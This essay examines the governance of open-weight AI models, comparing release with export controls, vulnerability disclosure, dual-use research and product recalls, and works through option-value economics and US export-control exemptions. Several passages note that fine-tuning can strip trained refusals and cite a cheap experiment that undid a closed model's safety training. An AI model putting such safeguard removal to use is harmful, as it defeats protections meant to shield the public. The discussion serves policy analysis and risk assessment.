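# Governing open AI weights: lessons from export controls, vulnerability disclosure, dual-use research and product recalls

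## What an open-weight release is and what cannot be undone

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model does. Some developers, such as the US companies Anthropic and OpenAI, keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Others, including the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai, publish weights as files. Once other people have copied the files, the developer cannot get them back. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes open-weight releases as irreversible.

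Open-weight releases are widespread. China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Long before AI, other fields had to deal with things that are hard to take back, such as a published blueprint, a known security flaw in a popular program, a method for making a virus more dangerous, or a car with bad brakes, and each field has its own rules. Whether those rules could also govern open weights depends on exactly what a developer gives up at release.

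### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds those numbers with its weights through many layers to calculate a probability for each possible next word fragment. Training adjusts the weights over a vast number of examples until the predictions are good. The weights hold everything the model has learned. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (for most purposes, another word for weights). Developers anywhere may download, run and adapt it, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

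News reports often call such models "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) objects that open source traditionally means publishing everything needed to rebuild the software, and most AI developers hold back their training data and much of their code. Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce Kimi K3 from scratch, but they can use and change it, which is what matters for control.

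When someone uses a hosted model, their text goes to the company's servers and an answer comes back, while the weights stay on those servers. Users who download a model run the weights on their own or a rented computer, and nothing needs to return to the developer. A developer can offer a model as a hosted service first and release the weights later. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, as a hosted service on 23 October 2026 and posted the weights on 4 November. Moonshot could have shut the model off completely during those twelve days.

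K3.1 Pro is probably the leading open-weight model, though it is still some months behind the best closed ones. The Chinese technology site ITHome reported that K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 real working sessions (问舟, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, 2026). A month later, it still ranked among the strongest open models, according to EconoTimes (*Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is another recent open-weight model.

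Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. For example, someone who wants a model to draft contracts can train it on a few thousand good ones, which slightly adjusts its weights. This takes far less data and computing than the original training. Some methods reduce the computing further by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added numbers, but the results are somewhat worse.

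Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers build some into the weights, by training the model to refuse certain requests or by weakening a skill before release. For example, Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working software exploits, according to the company's launch post, as cited in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Other safeguards run outside the weights, on the host's machines. A filter is a separate program that checks requests and answers, and monitoring means recording what each account does and looking for abuse.

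Someone who downloads the weights gets the first kind of safeguard with them but can choose not to use the second. They can then remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which ordinary users accidentally weakened a model's refusals through small, apparently harmless training changes that standard tests often failed to flag.

### Five powers after release

After releasing an item, a releaser may still be able to retrieve the copies, exclude users, repair the item, observe its use and warn its holders. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that a developer can update filters, revoke access, monitor use or switch the system off only until the weights become publicly downloadable. After that, Zhang holds, "none of these interventions exist". This is nearly right, but the developer keeps some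 ability to repair the model and warn its holders.

To retrieve weights it has published, a company would have to find and erase every copy, and it does not know where the copies are. A company that only hosts its model has never handed over the weights, so it has nothing to retrieve, though it cannot take back answers the model has already given.

Anthropic used its power to exclude users in June 2026. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export control order, received on 12 June, that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, and it did so at once. If Anthropic had published the weights a month earlier, the same order would have shut down its own service,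 but every downloaded copy would have kept running.

After release, an open-weight developer's remaining control is a licence that forbids certain uses. A licence helps against an identifiable company with assets. Özcan and colleagues doubt that it helps much beyond such cases, and point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence prohibited it.

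The Fable affair also shows how a hosted model can be repaired. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls and that access began returning on 1 July. According to Kanchwala in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, the models came back with a new classifier, a filter trained to recognise and block attempts at exploitation. Every user got the fix, whether or not they wanted it. An open-weight developer can publish a better version, but Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. Users who liked the fault are the least likely to do so. When Moonshot posted K3.1 Pro, all existing copies of K3 stayed as they were.

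Developers also lose most of their ability to observe how a model is used once they release its weights. A company that hosts a model can see each request, but the developer of a downloaded model sees only download counts and traffic through its own service, and learns nothing about a copy on a private server. Researchers have tried to mark individual copies with distinctive patterns in the weights, or to determine whether one model descends from another, but Bengio and colleagues describe making such marks survive later modification as an open problem.

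Warning users is the measure that remains most workable after an open-weight release, because any developer can post a notice. But the developer has no list of everyone who holds the weights, and the chain of holders can be long. The Singaporean model Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, for example, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. If Alibaba found a dangerous flaw in Qwen, a company using the Singaporean version would learn of it only if someone in between passed the warning on or the company saw it in the news.

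The table compares a hosted and an open-weight model with three older kinds of release.

| Item | Retrieve copies | Exclude users | Repair the item | Observe its use | Warn its holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Nothing to retrieve | Yes | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes | Yes, through accounts |
| Open-weight model | No | No, apart from lawsuits | Only for those who take the new version | Only on the releaser's own service | By public notice |
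| Published paper | No | No | By a correction; old copies stay | Citations, little else | By public notice |
| Disclosed software flaw | No | No | Yes, by patching the software | In part, when defenders detect attacks | Yes, through advisories and update systems |
| Sold car | Yes, if the owner cooperates | Rarely | Yes, at a workshop or by software update | In part, through complaints and accident reports | Yes, through registration records |

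On these five counts, an open-weight model is most like a published paper. But a reader has to understand a paper and then do the work it describes, whereas a model does part of the work itself. Nobody can make attackers forget a software flaw, but the vendor can change the software that contains it, and knowledge of the flaw becomes less useful as users install the patch.

### What makes a release irrecoverable

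A release is irrecoverable once the releaser can neither retrieve the copies nor stop their use. The developer may still have some ability to make repairs, observe use and issue warnings, and so may still have duties.

Leaked or stolen weights can be just as impossible to recall as released ones, but their developer did not choose to release them. This difference affects which rules are useful, because a review before publication cannot stop a thief. Preventing theft requires security measures such as locked-down networks, vetted staff and protected hardware. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They expect a theft would be at least as dangerous as a deliberate release, since closed models are more capable on average and a thief need not apply any safeguards.

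Irreversible harm is also separate from irreversible release. Most releases that cannot be recalled do little damage. Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, held more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, and Özcan and colleagues, who favour tighter rules, acknowledged that widespread catastrophic misuse had not occurred. They rightly add that this is poor evidence about more capable models. A hosted model may also cause lasting harm before its owner switches it off, for example by helping a swindler take someone's savings.

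People also call a release irreversible when reversing it would be expensive but possible. Anthropic cut off all the customers of two of its models for more than two weeks, surely at considerable cost, and a carmaker that recalls a million vehicles is in a similar position. When money is the only obstacle, a regulator can order the reversal and make somebody pay for it. A fine cannot bring back a file when nobody can identify who holds copies.

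### Two hard cases

K3.1 Pro is so large that few people can run it. Its 2.8 trillion weights fill 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, and still take up 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each. The model uses only about 104 billion weights to process any one fragment of text, but the machine has to keep all of them in memory. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running a model takes about 20 per cent more memory than the weights alone, and prices an Nvidia H200 chip with 141 gigabytes at roughly $32,000. On those figures, running the compressed model would take twelve chips, which would cost about $380,000 before servers and electricity. In the paper's terms, such a model would be available but not very accessible.

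K3's release is irrecoverable despite the model's size, because the definition depends on what the releaser can do, and Moonshot cannot control who buys or rents the chips to run it. Outside hosting was part of the release's appeal. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, and Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, observed that published weights would let other organisations host the model themselves. If most people use a giant model through a few cloud companies, those companies keep some control because they can exclude and observe their own customers. That control may not last, since developers can train much smaller models to imitate large ones. Small models derived in this way from DeepSeek's R1 could already run on a personal computer in early 2025.

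The second case is a model that its host deletes within an hour. Bengio and colleagues write that deletion puts a significant barrier in front of casual users. It does nothing about copies that somebody has already stored or posted elsewhere. Whether the release can be undone therefore depends on whether anyone finished downloading the model, and larger models take longer to download. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the 5.6 terabytes of K3.1 Pro take more than twelve hours, while a model with 8 billion weights, about 16 gigabytes, takes some two minutes. Data centres have much faster connections, but a developer that pulled a giant model after an hour might still find from the host's logs that nobody had downloaded a complete copy, and so it would have recovered the release. It could hardly hope for that with a small model. A release becomes irrecoverable once someone has a complete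 copy that the releaser can neither reach nor disable. That may happen minutes after publication or, for an obscure model, never.

### Four bodies of rules and one test

Export controls require a licence to transfer listed goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals. They generally do not cover information that is already available to the public without restriction.

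Coordinated disclosure means reporting a software flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishing it once it is fixed or a deadline passes. The aim is to get the fix to users before attackers learn of the flaw.

Dual-use research of concern is life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Funders, institutions and journals review such work, sometimes before the experiments begin and sometimes before publication.

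Product recall law requires companies to take back, or put out of use, dangerous products that users already have, and the EU can now order the recall of some AI models. Withdrawal is milder and stops further supply of a product that has not yet reached its users.

Each of these mechanisms depends on some condition in its own field, and the transfer test is whether that condition also holds for open weights. A car recall depends on a register that connects each car to an owner, and on an owner who wants the brakes to work. Nobody keeps a register of downloaded models, and the holder who worries a developer most is the one who removed the model's refusals on purpose. The recall therefore fails the test for private copies, though it might pass for a cloud company that rents out Kimi K3 under its own name.

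## Does irreversibility justify caution before release?

Nobody can recall private copies of a model, so a rule meant to keep dangerous weights from spreading has to act before release. The usual argument for caution starts from this irreversibility. It also relies on the premise that a developer will know more about a model's dangers after running it for a year than on launch day. A developer that hosts the model during that time can still publish the weights later. Waiting is therefore valuable in itself, because it keeps both choices available until the developer knows more. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) makes one of the fullest cases for such caution.

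Irreversibility counts against release, but how much depends on several disputed factors, above all which other models people can already get.

### The economics of irreversible decisions

Economists worked out this reasoning in the 1970s for decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked when to develop a natural area if development is permanent and nobody yet knows what the area would be worth untouched. Claude Henry published the same result that year.

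Quasi-option value is the increase in expected benefit that comes from waiting and choosing with better information. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a cost-benefit manual, explains it with the example of a forest. A government can clear the forest for farming now, or wait one period and find out whether it holds valuable genetic material. If the government waits, keeping the forest is worth 320 if the material is there and 60 if it isn't, while clearing it late is worth 140 either way. The government would therefore keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, a choice it gives up if it clears at once.

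Analysts miss this value when they replace an uncertain future benefit with its average and then decide as if they will learn nothing more. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that he has done this and that it may seem irrational.

If the immediate gains are large enough, taking an irreversible action at once is the best choice even when more information is on its way. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes the original 1974 article as saying that such an action may still be right, and that irreversibility only lowers its benefits before the usual weighing against costs. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) says in summary that a decision-maker facing uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn "will optimally delay", even at a cost. Its formal definition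 is weaker, requiring only that someone who expects better information stay at least as close to the most flexible option as someone who expects worse information.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer must decide what to do with a new model over two periods of, say, a year each. Publishing the weights is worth b per period to the world. Hosting the model is worth a smaller amount, c, because fewer people can use or adapt it. With probability p the model proves dangerous, and if its weights have already been published, misuse causes harm L in the second period. After a year of hosting, the developer knows whether the model is dangerous and can publish the weights if it is safe or shut the service down if it is not.

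Opening at once is worth 2b − pL. Hosting first is worth c + (1 − p)b. Hosting first is therefore better when

pL > b(1 + p) − c.

The right-hand side is the loss from waiting. It is b − c, the benefit lost in the first year, plus pb, the useful work people would have got in the second year from a model that the developer now withholds.

With b = 10, c = 6 and p = 0.1, the loss from waiting is 5, so L, the harm in the bad case, must exceed 50, which is five times what open weights are worth in a year.

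| Loss L if the model is dangerous | Open at once | Host first, then decide | Host in both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16 | 15 | 12 |
| 60 | 14 | 15 | 12 |
| 100 | 10 | 15 | 12 |

The middle row shows the effect the economists had in mind. When L is 60, a developer that expects to learn nothing should publish, since publishing yields 14 and keeping the model closed yields 12. A developer that expects to learn should host the model first, which yields 15. Learning changes the decision only when L is between 50 and 80. Below 50, the developer should publish even if it expects to learn, and above 80 it should keep the model closed even if it will never learn more.

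Suppose that if this developer holds back, a substitute will cause the same loss anyway with probability 0.8. Waiting then prevents the loss only one time in five, so it is justified only if 0.2pL exceeds 5, which requires L to exceed 250. The substitute moves the threshold much further than the prospect of learning does. The OECD chapter describes a similar result from one of the few attempts to measure quasi-option value. In that study of Costa Rican forests, uncertainty justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

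The example's simplifications affect the threshold in both directions. If the developer could keep a dangerous model running safely behind filters, waiting would give up less and the threshold would fall from 50 to 44. If published weights could also do damage in the first year, it would fall further. But hosting can also cause harm. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with as few as ten examples and for less than 20 cents. A host can close such a service once it notices the abuse, but some harm may occur before then.

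The developer in the example also cares about everybody's losses, and real companies may not. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) models the same choice, between opening irreversibly and staying closed for another period, for a firm that compares its own profits. Waiting has option value for such a firm too, but that value is commercial, so the firm may wait or publish for reasons that have little to do with L.

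### Marginal risk

The substitute in the example illustrates the main objection to caution, which is that a release may add little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing models and other sources already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, published by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues in early 2024, argued that much of the alarm about open models had ignored marginal risk. It cited an MIT study of what open language models could tell someone trying to make pandemic pathogens. The study concluded that weights should not spread, but it had not checked what the same person could find on the internet. When RAND and OpenAI made that comparison, neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with the internet alone.

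Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing a release. The assessor identifies the threat and who poses it, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes existing defences, estimates how much risk open models add, considers how easily defenders could cope with that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low at the time for automated discovery of software flaws, but considerable and hard to defend against for fake sexual images of real people.

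The US government adopted much the same approach. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), from the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), sets three conditions for calling a risk marginal. The risk must be greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies and smaller AI models, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. The last condition matters most here because no restriction can affect those weights.

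The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, according to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Withholding a model that is no better than the open models already available prevents very little, but withholding a frontier model might delay the spread of a capability by several months. The value of that delay depends on who uses the time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models this using how quickly attackers find substitutes and how many defenders are ready. A closed model is only a partial substitute for an open one, because its host can refuse requests and ban users.

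The low risk estimates from 2024 were also for much weaker models. Kapoor and colleagues warned at the time that minimal marginal risk did not rule out risk later. Moonshot weakened the exploit-writing skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it, which suggests that at least one leading open developer no longer regards the risk as negligible.

Small increases in risk can also add up if regulators compare each model only with those already public, because every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose ten models are released in turn, and each raises the yearly chance of a disaster by half a percentage point, for a total of five points. A regulator who weighed each release's added risk against its added benefit would still get the total roughly right, but one who asked only whether the added risk was small would approve all ten. Regulators would avoid this mistake if they compared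 each model with those public on a fixed date, or set a limit on the total added risk.

Substitutes can also make the reasoning circular. Take two developers with equally capable models and the numbers from the example, with L at 200. If there is a danger, it is the same in both models, and the loss happens once. Each developer expects the other to publish with probability 0.8, so each calculates that its own release adds an expected loss of only 4, less than the 5 it would give up by waiting, and both publish. Together they produce benefits of 40 and an expected loss of 20, for a net 20, when hosting first would have given them 30. Each would have waited if it had trusted the other to wait. "Someone else will release it anyway" can be true for every developer and still lead them all to a bad result. A rule or agreement that binds both would solve this, but it is difficult to achieve when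 one is American and the other Chinese. NTIA similarly says that restrictions on weights depend in significant part on international alignment, and adds that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another.

### What a developer can learn by waiting

Waiting to decide has value only if the developer learns in the meantime, as Fisher stresses, or if the world becomes safer. The example assumed that the developer had perfect knowledge after one year. If hosting instead exposed only half of all dangerous models, hosting first and opening later would beat opening at once only when L exceeded 90. But keeping the model closed for good already beats opening it when L exceeds 80. No value of L would then make temporary caution the best choice, so the developer should either open the model at once or keep it closed for good.

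Some knowledge may come only from release. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that becomes available independently of a project from information that only the project can produce. An oil company has to drill to learn whether there is oil off the Californian coast, which slightly strengthens the case for drilling. But biologists can study the harm to wildlife without drilling, and Fisher and Hanemann thought such separate research could usually settle environmental questions.

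Open weights have elements of both. NTIA argued that banning releases would limit the evidence that researchers and regulators need, and much safety research requires the weights. Nobody can fully predict what millions of people will do with a model. But a developer can learn much of what it needs without a public release. It can fine-tune its own model to find the worst that others could make it do, lend the weights to vetted researchers, and watch how customers try to abuse the hosted version. It could also publish a smaller model first, much like drilling an exploratory well. A full release would mostly add information about actual use, and the developer sees little of how people use a downloaded model.

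Seger and colleagues give a reason to wait even if nothing new is learned about the model in the meantime. They write that some models will be too risky to open "at least initially" but may become safe to open later, as society grows more resilient and safety methods improve. In the example, L would fall over time. A model that can break into unpatched hospital systems does less harm once the hospitals have patched them.

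### What waiting costs

The example set the loss from hosting a model instead of publishing it at 4 a year. Some users would put it much higher. A hospital that may not send patient records to an outside company can run an open model on its own machines. A university can take the model apart, and a ministry can train it on a language that no large company serves well. Kapoor and colleagues also list the developer's inability to withdraw access as one of the properties that bring benefits. Irreversibility worries regulators, but it also means that nobody can cut off users of downloaded weights the way Anthropic cut off its customers in June 2026.

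That security matters most outside the United States and China. Gomes cites a count showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, 30 of them with the graphics chips that AI needs. Gomes also cites an estimate that the United States has about three quarters of the world's performance in large AI computing clusters and China about 15 per cent. For most other countries, a hosted-only policy would mean renting AI from a few foreign companies. Cheap access would not remove this dependence, because the companies could still change their terms.

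Delay can also have irreversible effects. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that waiting sometimes means missing a window of opportunity, and American companies claim that there is one here. In July 2026 Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and others signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, which they said would undermine competition and drive users to Chinese systems (Chow 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). The signatories have money at stake, as Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, but the worry has some basis. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over a year and that more than 200,000 models are derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Developers who have built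 their products on one family of models may not switch back.

These objections are strong against a lasting national ban, but weaker against holding back one unusually capable model for a few months while users still have the previous open models and the hosted version of the new one.

### Does restriction push use out of sight?

Gomes raises a different objection. If governments restrict access to open models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled hardware. Use that could be partly audited then moves to where nobody can audit it, so the restriction reduces visibility without a matching reduction in risk.

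Evidence from neighbouring fields shows that people evade controls when they badly want something. The US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. Neither case measures what happens when a developer withholds weights. A smuggler can buy a chip that is on sale elsewhere, and an employee can open a banned website on a phone, but anyone who wants weights that have never left the developer's servers has to steal them.

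Displacement does not always reduce what authorities can see. They already cannot see someone running a downloaded model on a private computer, so they lose no information if that person switches to another downloaded model. They do lose some if a company moves from a domestic cloud provider to a foreign one. Gomes explicitly objects to restriction without governed alternatives, and a hosted service with subsidised access for researchers and poorer countries would be such an alternative. Gomes accepts that it would keep more of the activity within auditors' reach, though some people would still evade it. Displacement is therefore a good reason to make hosted access cheap and broad during any delay.

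### From monitoring to exemption

People who agree that release is irreversible have drawn quite different policy conclusions. Seger and colleagues accepted in 2023 that open release had done much more good than harm so far, and that existing models arguably did not pose the most extreme dangers. They expected this to change, and wanted governments to enforce risk assessments, by licensing if necessary. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues similarly proposed a tiered scheme in which a developer would have to demonstrate more safety before opening a more capable model. They warned that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

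After reading 332 public comments, NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify either restricting open weights or permanently ruling out restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits. This is also an option-value argument, but the option is the government's power to restrict later, which covers only future models. NTIA acknowledged that evidence of a danger might emerge only after models that posed it had been released, and proposed watching closed models as an early warning. It called the time before open models catch up the "policymaking runway". On the British estimate for cyber capabilities, that runway is now four to seven months, which is very little time to write a rule.

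In 2026 the White House chose a lighter approach. An executive order in June allowed the government to get access to certain models up to 30 days before release, and on 4 August officials showed companies a framework for voluntary testing. The plan exempts open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Unnamed insiders cited in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) said that only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities would go to the government for testing, although open models might face review later if their capabilities improved sharply.

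If irreversibility were the only consideration, exempting open models from testing would be backwards. A company can withdraw a closed model after a bad test result, but it can't recall open weights, so an open model needs testing before release. The exemption is easier to defend on grounds of capability, because the best closed models are ahead and testing them shows what open ones may soon be able to do. That defence works only if officials act on the results before comparable open models are released. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, so a review of American releases would miss them anyway, which is partly why Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

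## Why export controls exempt published information

Governments already have export control law to help keep dangerous models out of foreign hands. In the United States, these controls rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Cremean (2026) describes as central to the dispute over American AI exports. But because of the published exemption, a US company that needs a licence to send a file to one engineer in Shanghai may not need one to post the same file publicly.

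Few people object to the exemption for material that everyone can already read. The dispute over model weights is about the fact that it also lets people publish new material without asking permission.

### What counts as published

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods and knowledge that may also have military uses. An exporter first works out whether an item is subject to the regulations, and then whether it needs a licence, which depends on the item, destination, recipient and use. Many items subject to the regulations do not need one. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, which covers the first step, applies the regulations to everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign products made with American parts or technology.

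The regulations treat knowledge as "technology" or "software". The statute defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using something, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The regulations use "required" instead of "necessary". Software means programs, which are sequences of instructions a computer can carry out.

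Weights fit neither definition neatly. They are numbers, not instructions, and a person who has them does not learn how to make anything from them. BIS put weights in the technology category when it wrote a control on them in January 2025, although its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also describes AI models as "software programs that comprise a series of mathematical operations". The choice of category hardly matters for publication, because the exemption covers both technology and software.

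Under section 734.7(a), unclassified technology or software counts as published once somebody has made it available to the public without restricting its further dissemination. Examples include subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences, and posting on public websites. Publishing does not require prior permission. The exemption also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that a researcher sends to co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers, hoping to publish it.

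Suppose an American company downloads Kimi K3 to a server in Virginia. The regulations would normally apply to that copy because it is in the United States, but K3 is published, so the company can freely send the file to its office in Dubai. If the company then fine-tunes K3 on its own chemical data and keeps the result private, the exemption doesn't cover the new weights. Whether the Dubai office can receive them depends on the control list and on who works there.

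The phrase about restrictions leaves some cases in doubt. Weights on a public download page clearly count as published. Weights in a repository where the developer approves each applicant by name probably do not, since the approval is meant to keep some people out. Some licences let anyone download a model but forbid certain uses, as Meta's does for military purposes. Those weights most likely still count as published, because the licence restricts how people may use them, not who may have them.

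### Research and review before publication

Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. Universities would struggle with this if their research stayed controlled until publication. Section 734.8 therefore exempts technology and software from fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Research counts as fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish and widely share such results, and if the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons.

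Researchers can lose this exemption through a review before publication, depending on who reviews the work and why. The exemption survives if a sponsor checks a draft for confidential information it supplied, or for patentable ideas if this delays publication only temporarily. It also survives when federal laboratories put their own scientists' papers through a clearance system. But if researchers agree to let a sponsor block publication because the results look dangerous, the unpublished results become subject to the regulations until that restriction ends. Researchers who voluntarily submit work to the US government for review keep the exemption if they release the work in line with the review's outcome.

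A university group training an open model could therefore let foreign doctoral students handle the weights before release. A company that treats its models as trade secrets could not rely on the research rule. If a lab starts out open but later decides to withhold its weights, that decision makes them subject to the regulations. An open developer should keep the exemption if it takes part in voluntary government testing of the kind set up in June 2026. It would probably lose the exemption if it agreed to give a private safety institute a veto over release, which is an odd result for anyone who wants developers to seek outside review.

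### Arms rules and the international wording

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and the technical data behind them, also exempt information in the public domain, but on narrower terms. The exemption lists bookshops, libraries, patents, conferences in the United States and university research, but does not mention the internet. Its general entry, for public release in any form, applies only "after approval by the cognizant U.S. government department or agency", so publication may itself need permission. ITAR does not cover a general-purpose language model, but it might cover a model built to guide a missile, and the developer could not escape the rules just by uploading it.

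Most other Western countries follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate their lists of controlled goods. Its notes exempt technology and software "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyright does not count as a restriction. The EU copies this wording into its dual-use regulation. Wassenaar and the EU also exempt basic research, but only if its main purpose is to discover fundamental principles rather than to reach a practical goal. A European laboratory training a useful chatbot would therefore have trouble qualifying, whereas an American laboratory can qualify for the US exemption by being free to publish.

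Neither the Wassenaar notes nor the EU regulation clearly settles whether publishing itself needs a licence, since the information is not public until it is published. Dutch officials once concluded that publishing a paper on bird flu needed one.

### Futility, science and speech

Governments have three main reasons for exempting published information, and they apply to a weight file to different degrees.

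Licensing the export of a book is futile if a foreign government can buy it in a shop. The same reasoning applies to weights that are already public, because no one can control all the copies. Before release, however, one company holds the only copies, and a rule could still stop them from spreading. Schiffer (2026) argues more broadly in *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* that controls can gain time but cannot stop AI from spreading through open releases. But gaining time may be the purpose of controlling a model that is several months ahead of the open ones.

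A related complaint is that an American licence requirement would not have stopped any of the capable open models Hedlin lists, such as GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, because they are all Chinese.

Scientists argued during the Cold War that the United States gained more from open exchange of research than it lost to Soviet readers. In 1985 President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 made it policy to keep the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to classify results if the government needed to control them. An industry letter posted by Microsoft (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. It credits open software with creating a shared foundation of knowledge for American engineers, and presents open weights as a way to give more people access to advanced AI and control over it.

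Weights have scientific value, but unlike a paper, they mostly pass on an ability rather than understanding. BIS noted in 2025 that weights are valuable because the designs of AI models and their supporting code are often public or easy to work out. A developer can publish its methods, test results and failures without releasing the weights. The scientific argument is therefore stronger for giving researchers access than for giving everyone a copy, although letting a government choose the researchers would lose some of the openness that the 1985 policy was meant to protect.

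Openness also helps rival states. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of the US government's 2024 review of open models, warned that foreign developers can learn about designs and training techniques from them, and noted that leading labs had already built models on the architecture of Meta's Llama 2. Open models could undercut US controls on advanced chips, because a country that starts from someone else's finished model needs less computing power of its own.

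The third reason is freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make a speaker get permission before publishing. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. No human can read a weight file, which counts against calling it speech. But people publish weights to share their work with other researchers, much as they publish source code.

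*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, offers an older model for such protections. The Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and it required a prompt court ruling. Export law gives applicants much less protection. ECRA shields most licensing decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so Congress would probably need to add safeguards before officials used the act to license publication.

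Futility is the most intuitive of the three reasons for the exemption, but it applies only once the weights, or something equally good, are already public. For weights that nobody has posted yet, the case for the exemption therefore depends on protecting science and possibly speech.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS tried to make this distinction for AI in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, anywhere in the world. An exception covered recipients in 18 allied countries, such as Japan. For everyone else, officials would have judged applications by the country, the amount of computing power or the model's performance, and the recipient's security measures. BIS wanted to let American companies run their models in foreign data centres, but only under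 strict security.

The control covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) but exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since a spy would gain little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. A closed model could therefore become exempt when a competitor published the weights of a stronger one.

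Gomes calls the exclusion for open models the "open-weight paradox". The exclusion seems even stranger given BIS's argument that sending advanced weights abroad carried some risk of theft or diversion, even when the recipient was a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls. By that reasoning, publishing the weights is far riskier than sending them to such a company.

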